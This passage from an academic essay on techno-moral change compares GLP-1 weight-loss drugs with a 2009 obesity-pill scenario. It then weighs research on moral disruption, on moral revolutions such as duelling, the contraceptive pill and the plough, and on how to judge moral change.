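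Nobody designed the research on these drugs to test the 2009 scenario, so comparing the two is a matter of interpretation. The drugs' spread does resemble the story, in that they began with a medical group and then reached other people. Freeman and Emerick, in *Ozempic, Coerced Weight-Loss, and Threats to Rationality*, report a 700% increase in four years among patients without diabetes. They also note that in November 2025 the US government announced large price cuts and coverage under Medicare, its health insurance for older people. The following month US regulators approved a daily semaglutide tablet for weight loss, so a real obesity pill now exists. Germany's health ministry, by contrast, refused public funding because it considered such drugs a matter of "individual responsibility and personal lifestyle".

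The imagined pill let people eat without limit or penalty, whereas GLP-1 drugs reduce their desire to eat. Users are also advised to diet and exercise, many suffer nausea, and the benefit lasts only as long as they take the drug. "The liberation of fun" is therefore a poor description of what happened. Because they want less food, users come closer to the old ideal of moderation than to hedonism, although a moralist would object that they did not get there by practice.

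Many people do seem to make that objection. *Even with diet and exercise, Ozempic use reduces perceived effort and praiseworthiness* (Bachmakova, Buyukbabani and colleagues, 2025) reports two online experiments with Americans chosen to match the population by age, sex and ethnicity. The first, in May 2024, had 306 participants after exclusions, and the second, in January 2025, had 679. Each participant read about Susan or Jim, who had always been overweight and had lost 50 pounds in a year. In different versions, the character had taken up a healthy diet and regular exercise, used Ozempic, or done both. Participants then rated the character on scales from 0 to 100.

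| How the character lost weight | Effort, 2024 | Effort, 2025 | Praise, 2024 | Praise, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diet and exercise | 68.4 | 71.3 | 88.5 | 88.9 |
| Diet, exercise and Ozempic | 59.4 | 61.9 | 76.1 | 83.4 |
| Ozempic, nothing else mentioned | 35.7 | 43.2 | 68.5 | 71.8 |

(The article's text swaps the last two praise averages for 2025, but its statistical comparisons make the order clear.)

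Characters who dieted and exercised earned less praise if they also took Ozempic. Bachmakova and colleagues suggest that participants may have assumed dieting is easier with less appetite. In the second experiment, participants also thought that the values of someone who had used only Ozempic had changed less than those of someone who had dieted and exercised (averages of 36.5 and 48.6). This judgment is close to the imagined moralist's complaint that the pill lets people buy what they would otherwise have to achieve.

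The results count against a quick end to moralising about weight, at least in the United States. They don't show whether attitudes had changed since the drugs arrived, because there is no earlier measurement for comparison. They also don't measure blame for being fat, since every character in the experiments had lost weight. Someone can admire dieters more than Ozempic users and still regard obesity as a disease. Even Ozempic users who did nothing else scored around 70 for praise, so participants hardly condemned them.

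Philosophers have since had a debate much like the imagined one. Ryan and Savulescu defend prescribing semaglutide for weight loss against the charge that it is "the easy way out". The promoters in the 2009 scenario call self-control outdated, whereas Ryan and Savulescu argue that users still need effort and dedication and take real risks, much like athletes who use performance-enhancing drugs. They thus accept that effort deserves praise, which suggests that the norm is more durable than the scenario implied. A second article, *The ethics of Wegovy* (Ryan and Savulescu, 2025), criticises the "argument from virtue", according to which the drug keeps children from developing self-control and resilience.

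They also mean more by autonomy than the imagined promoters did, who meant little more than consumer choice. They think people who take semaglutide gain some control over their own desires, because the drug stops them wanting food they would rather not want. They argue that the worry that governments will neglect the causes of obesity is a reason to hold governments to account, not to withhold the drug.

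Räsänen and Ahola-Launonen (2025), in *Weighty matters*, take roughly the position of the imagined policymakers. They argue that treating drugs as the solution to socially produced health problems makes structural reform seem less urgent. They also object to an individualistic idea of autonomy that ignores how stigma, discrimination and economic inequality affect people's decisions about treatment. The 2009 chapter contains both arguments. Ryan (2025), in *Reply*, accepts that the original essay lacked a broader conception of autonomy, but holds that the two sides largely agree. *Too Big to Lose Weight* (2025) adds a financial argument to the old complaint about medicalisation, claiming that manufacturers with great market power put investors' expectations ahead of preventing disease.

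The scenario left out some of the actual debate. In it, price was the main obstacle to fair access, but in reality demand for weight loss also contributed to drug shortages for people with diabetes. Blame also faded in the scenario once obesity counted as a disease. Some critics whom Ryan and Savulescu discuss fear the opposite, that people who stay fat will seem to have no excuse once a treatment exists, and that those who cannot afford it will be told to work harder.

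These critics also question whether fat people need to become thin at all. This argument fits NEST-ethics, in which one standard move is to deny that the promised benefit is a benefit. In 2009 the authors used that move only to ask whether thinness through medication counts as health or has any value. Both of their starting positions assumed that people should lose weight, so nobody in the story could defend staying fat. The 2011 stories mention subcultures that admire large bodies, but only as a fading minority.

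## How well the theory explains and judges moral change

Some technologies change people's moral habits almost unnoticed, while others cause years of argument. Swierstra describes the arguments well, but his cycle of routine, destabilisation and restabilisation does not explain why only some technologies provoke them. Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel (2022), in *Moral Uncertainty in Technomoral Change*, call this an "explanatory gap".

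### Why some technologies disrupt morality

To show that a routine can change without disruption, they imagine a country where people preach chastity one year and, once the pill arrives, celebrate reproductive autonomy the next. Everyone has to break some old habits, like someone who moves from the countryside to the city, but nobody is confused or angry. Disruption can occur without a change in routine, too. A chip for selecting children's traits might alarm people before anyone had used it, and make them cling harder to the values they already held. New routines can also develop alongside old ones and cause trouble only when everybody needs a common rule.

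Not all of this counts against Swierstra. He never claimed that a routine must change before people argue about it, and the quarrel in the obesity pill scenario begins with mere promises. On his account, people start to reflect only when a routine stops working. No routine stops working in the imagined country, so he would expect calm there too. But he doesn't explain how to tell which technologies will stop a routine from working, or for whom.

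Nickel and colleagues answer that disruption begins with moral uncertainty, in which people do not know which values apply to their situation or how to apply them. They found nobody in the historical record who was unsure which moral theory is correct, which is what philosophers often mean by the term. The people they studied were unsure how to describe their situation. Doctors who did not know whether a patient on a ventilator was dead, for example, also did not know what they owed him. Such uncertainty is distressing, so people look for new concepts or reinterpret old ones. Following Dewey, Nickel and colleagues call this search "inquiry". It differs from ordinary controversy because the participants still think they might agree.

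Their main new example is the early pregnancy test, which women could use at home from the late 1970s. Before then, they needed a doctor to confirm a pregnancy. Many doctors opposed the test because they expected women to use it wrongly, and in 1976 one practitioner wrote to the *American Journal of Public Health* asking for a law to limit "such potentially dangerous kits". The medical profession was concerned with who had the authority to establish that a woman was pregnant.

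Most of the women who later described their experiences to the US National Institutes of Health had taken the test alone and decided what to do before telling anyone. Buying it was less private. Health officials, advice books and women's magazines linked its users with promiscuity, and many women travelled to buy it in another town, where nobody would recognise them. As the movement for reproductive rights gained ground, people began to see buying the test as a woman taking charge of her own body.

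Nickel and colleagues call this pattern "differential disruption". The same device raises different moral questions for different people, depending on who controls it, what expertise it requires and their position in society. The contraceptive pill had a similar effect. Many black American women distrusted birth control programmes because of a history of coercion, but they also had to resist black nationalist leaders who wanted them to have more children. The authors found less uncertainty among people further from the users, and more of those people defended fixed positions. Personal doubts also tended to disappear from the record after some years, even when the public controversy continued.

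Differential disruption is the most useful part of their account because it helps scenario writers ask better questions. In the obesity pill story, moralists and policymakers do most of the arguing. A writer using this idea would also ask what a doctor has to decide when a patient wants the pill, and what a fat teenager has to decide when her parents offer it.

The pregnancy test is weaker evidence for moral uncertainty itself. One man recalled sniffing the test his wife had handed him because he had no idea what it was, but his confusion was not really moral. The practitioner who wanted a law sounds quite certain. A woman who went to another town to avoid gossip may have worried about her neighbours without having any doubts about the test. The brain death example is more convincing. In 1957, anaesthesiologists asked Pope Pius XII how to treat comatose patients. He left the definition of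 death to doctors, and two American newspapers drew opposite conclusions from his answer.

Explaining moral disruption by uncertainty also risks being circular, because Nickel and colleagues include uncertainty in what they mean by disruption, describing the distress of moral uncertainty as its core. Their definition does exclude some cases, such as the software that cheated on car emissions tests, which caused outrage but no moral disruption because hardly anyone doubted that it was wrong. But they also say that a moment of uncertainty always accompanies a disrupted routine, and then suggest that social media may disrupt morality by bypassing uncertainty, since hostile groups no longer inquire into anything together. If they are right about social media, disruption can occur without uncertainty, and their earlier claim is too strong.

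### Four moral revolutions

Contraception, pregnancy tests and brain death are all medical examples. In *Pistols, pills, pork and ploughs*, Hopster, Arora and colleagues (2022) looked beyond medicine. They started with large moral changes and asked what part technology had played, whereas Swierstra usually starts with a device and asks what it does to morality. They define a technomoral revolution as a radical change in the morally significant practices of a whole group, to which technology makes a noteworthy contribution.

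| Episode | Technology | Norm | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duelling disappears in Britain by the mid-nineteenth century | Pistols replace swords | A gentleman defends his honour by fighting | Men without fencing training can take part, and the duel loses its prestige |
| Sexual morality changes in the West, especially from the 1960s | The pill and other contraceptives | Sex belongs in marriage and serves reproduction | Sex no longer carries much risk of pregnancy, and reformers gain a powerful tool |
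| Attitudes to farm animals change (unfinished) | Meat substitutes, cultured meat, cameras | People may treat animals as mere means | Concern for animals becomes easier to act on, and their suffering becomes visible |
| Gender roles diverge between farming societies | The plough | Men work in the fields and women at home | Ploughing rewards a division of labour that later customs preserve |

Early pistols were so inaccurate that duels became less deadly, so danger probably did not end the custom. Hopster and colleagues argue instead that pistols let tradesmen and businessmen fight duels, which gave aristocrats less reason to value duelling. Much of their evidence comes from the historian Robert Shoemaker, who rejects this explanation. In his London records, the vast majority of duellists were still gentlemen at the end of the eighteenth century, although the share of other men had grown.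 He thinks that ideas of honour had become gentler, and that men could defend their reputations in court or in the newspapers.

The authors' account of the plough relies on the economists Alberto Alesina, Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn. Ploughing takes upper-body strength and is hard to combine with childcare, so it is harder for men and women to share evenly than work with hoes and digging sticks. The economists found that cultures which traditionally used the plough have more unequal gender norms today, and fewer women who do paid work, sit in parliament or own firms. The effects are small, but they remain after controls for income, religion, family structure and many other factors.

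Across the episodes, new tools change what people can do and what they must give up to do it, which Danaher and Sætra also emphasise. Opposing sides can use the same tool, as when farms use cameras for security and activists use them to film the animals. The plough helped to create what the paper calls a moral niche, an environment in which some norms are more likely to survive than others. A technology can therefore support a moral order for centuries without anyone quarrelling over it, a possibility that Swierstra's cycle largely leaves out.

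In Swierstra's force field, a device may give a value a little more weight or attract some new followers to it. A moral revolution leaves a whole group with a recognisably different morality. The two kinds of change differ mainly in scale, since enough small shifts could add up to a revolution. The pill is a central example for both Swierstra and Hopster and colleagues. The latter concede that the word "revolution" fits some of their episodes badly. Meat production in Europe and North America has kept rising since the 1960s, despite growing concern for animals. Nobody knows what gender norms were like before the plough, so Hopster and colleagues speak of a divergence between societies in that case.

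Hopster and colleagues chose these four cases because technology seemed to have played a part in them. The cases can show that a mechanism is plausible, but not how common it is or how much of a change it explains. To find that out, researchers would also need to study technologies that did not change morality and moral revolutions in which technology played little part. Only the plough case includes a systematic comparison of societies that did and did not adopt the technology. For a similar test of the pistol case, researchers could check whether duelling declined earlier where middle-class men took it up earlier.

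### Did the pill change sexual morality?

Ibo van de Poel, who co-wrote the paper on moral uncertainty, also proposes standards for explanations of this sort in *Understanding value change* (2022). He takes three principles largely from the French sociologist Raymond Boudon. "Methodological singularism" means explaining a particular change in values instead of looking for laws that govern all such changes. "Methodological individualism" requires explaining the change through the actions of individuals, because institutions and technologies influence people but do not themselves act. The third principle, which goes back to Max Weber, is to interpret those actions as meaningful responses to the situation as people saw it.

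The claim that "the pill changed sexual morality" is too general to meet the first of these requirements, so van de Poel confines himself to the Netherlands. There the pill made sex less risky, individuals changed their behaviour, and their choices together weakened the dominant norm. This explanation works only if many people already wanted more freedom than the norm allowed. Research by Evert Ketting suggests that they did, and that personal values had begun to shift before the pill arrived in the early 1960s.

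Women's reasons for taking the pill also matter. Condoms were much older but had not caused a sexual revolution. The pill was less taboo than condoms because it was not directly connected with a particular act of sex and women could take it for medical reasons. By 1976, 40% of Dutch women were using it. Van de Poel doubts that all of them wanted a looser sexual morality, but they all contributed to the change.

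He also distinguishes what people personally believe from what they think others believe. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri has shown that a norm can survive when most people privately reject it, because each expects the others to enforce it. In countries such as Sudan and Burkina Faso, surveys found low support for female genital cutting even though the practice was widespread. If the Dutch norm of chastity was partly of this kind, the pill could have weakened it by making people less afraid of one another's disapproval, without changing many people's personal beliefs. Van de Poel does not show that this happened, but it would explain how public morality could change faster than private convictions usually do.

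When Dutch doctors began to recommend the pill, they hoped it would reduce abortions, but the abortion rate hardly changed. Ketting argues that people came to see pregnancy as something they could plan, and so became less willing to accept an accident. Women had previously ended only highly unwanted pregnancies, but now they increasingly ended unintended ones. If he is right, the pill prevented many pregnancies and also changed the standard by which women decided whether to continue the rest.

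In surveys that Hopster and colleagues cite, the share of Americans who thought premarital sex was "not wrong at all" rose from 29% in the early 1970s to 55% in the 2010s. These figures measure the change in the norm, but they cannot separate the pill's influence from that of growing individualism or women's employment. Comparing places where young women gained access to the pill at different times would come closer to isolating its influence. But a comparison of when they married or had children would measure only behaviour, and the timing of a woman's marriage may not reflect her views on chastity.

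A better test would compare the moral opinions of women who gained access to the pill early and late, not only their marriages. Without such evidence, it is reasonable to say that the pill helped people act on values many of them had already begun to hold. Swierstra's phrase "motor of moral change" suggests a larger role than the evidence supports.

### Which standard should judge the change?

A change in moral standards is hard to evaluate because people who use the old standards will tend to condemn it, while people who grew up with the new ones will tend to approve. Swierstra denies that techno-moral change implies relativism in any serious sense, and in 2009 he and his colleagues tried to explain how one could judge such change.

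They reject "moral presentism", which favours today's morals, because later generations may have learned something. They also reject "moral futurism", which favours future morals, because people today may see something their descendants will miss. By then the technology and the morality around it will have become entrenched together. People will have acquired interests and rights that depend on the technology, and some alternatives available now will be gone.

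The authors also do not want to appeal to eternal and universal standards, which they think would make people less curious and less willing to learn. This objection is weak because it concerns the effects of believing in such standards, not whether any exist. Someone who believes in a timeless moral truth but is unsure what it requires also has good reason to keep learning.

They recommend confronting present morality with an imagined one. They take from the German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer the idea that people can question their prejudices by seeking out conflicting views, without first finding a neutral standpoint. Readers of the obesity pill scenario can ask what is good about resisting food through willpower, and whether anything would be lost if a drug made it unnecessary. They may come to understand their own view better, or change it.

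Swierstra and colleagues compare this exercise to John Rawls's original position, a thought experiment in which people choose principles of justice without knowing what place they will have in society. They suggest that in both cases people deliberate more freely about a future society because they do not yet identify with its biases. The comparison holds only in part, because Rawls hides people's own interests from them, whereas readers of a scenario know whether they are fat, rich or employed by a drug company. Readers therefore still judge with the biases of the present, although they have some distance from those of the future. Swierstra and colleagues acknowledge that we cannot jump over our own "moral shadows", but they think it worth trying.

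Openness and willingness to learn are also values, and they need a defence. The authors call them core values because "they reflect the dynamism that defines our technological culture". This comes close to the presentism they have just rejected, because it justifies these values by their fit with the culture we happen to have. It also means that technology has helped to shape the standard by which people are supposed to judge it. A religious community that prized constancy would have no reason to adopt these values on such grounds.

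A more practical difficulty is how to tell moral learning from mere adaptation. In "the liberation of fun", people come to regard self-control as a kind of masochism. The scenario leaves open whether they have understood that there was never anything admirable about going hungry or have just got used to the pill. Swierstra wrote in 2013 that technology can lead to "more or better morals", for instance by enlarging the moral community, but "better" presupposes a standard. At the end of that article, he writes that if technology and morality keep learning from each other, it hardly matters how their problems are solved. Yet one remedy he listed for the organ shortage was to accept buying kidneys from poor people abroad, and it surely matters whether people choose that one.

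Swierstra could reply that learning differs from mere adaptation in how people reach the new norm. The remark about technology and morality hardening together suggests a test. People merely adapt when they accept what is left after the alternatives have gone. They learn when they consider the alternatives while these are still available, listen to those who stand to lose, and can explain why the new norm deals better with the original problem. A debate about the kidney trade that ignored the sellers would fail this test. But the test covers only procedure, and a good procedure can still lead to a bad conclusion.

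A further reply draws on Van de Poel's distinction between descriptive accounts, which explain why people's values changed, and normative accounts, which assess whether the change was for the better. Someone can accept Swierstra's whole explanation of the sexual revolution and still call it progress, decline or neither. His theory is mainly descriptive, so its lack of a rule for judging moral change doesn't make it a bad explanation. The lack is a more serious problem for the scenario method, which he and his colleagues recommend for improving moral judgment.

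To judge whether a moral change is justified, van de Poel finds it more promising to treat values as beliefs about what is good than as desires. A change is then justified if new information or experience gives people good reason to revise those beliefs. Treating values as desires would easily explain how they change. But if people who care about one another keep adjusting their desires to fit each other's, and one of them is an egoist who never adjusts, the whole group may end up wanting what the egoist wants. That would be a bad outcome, even though everyone would agree.

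This draws the line between learning and adaptation more clearly than Swierstra does. Hosts who stopped offering cigarettes had a reason, because they had learned that smoking kills. People who drop a norm only because a device has made it tiresome to follow don't have that kind of reason. Some cases are harder because people have to decide which experiences count as evidence. A contented user of the obesity pill has experience the moralist lacks, but the moralist will say the pill has spoiled her judgment.

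Van de Poel's verdict on the contraceptive pill shows how difficult this can be. He argues that views about acceptable sex changed but that what is actually acceptable probably did not, because he sees no obvious factor that would justify such a change. One fairly obvious candidate is that reliable contraception weakened the case against sex outside marriage, if part of that case was that such sex produced children whom nobody was prepared to support. The underlying principle, that people should not bring children into the world carelessly, could have stayed the same.

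Policymakers usually have to act before anyone has settled such questions. Hopster (2022), in *Future value change*, suggests that they focus on futures that are realistic and would be especially harmful, as climate scientists do when they cannot assign reliable probabilities. Policymakers would still need a moral standard to decide what counts as harmful, but perhaps a less contested one. For example, people who disagree about whether a life without self-control is good may well agree that a drug should not leave the poor sicker than before.
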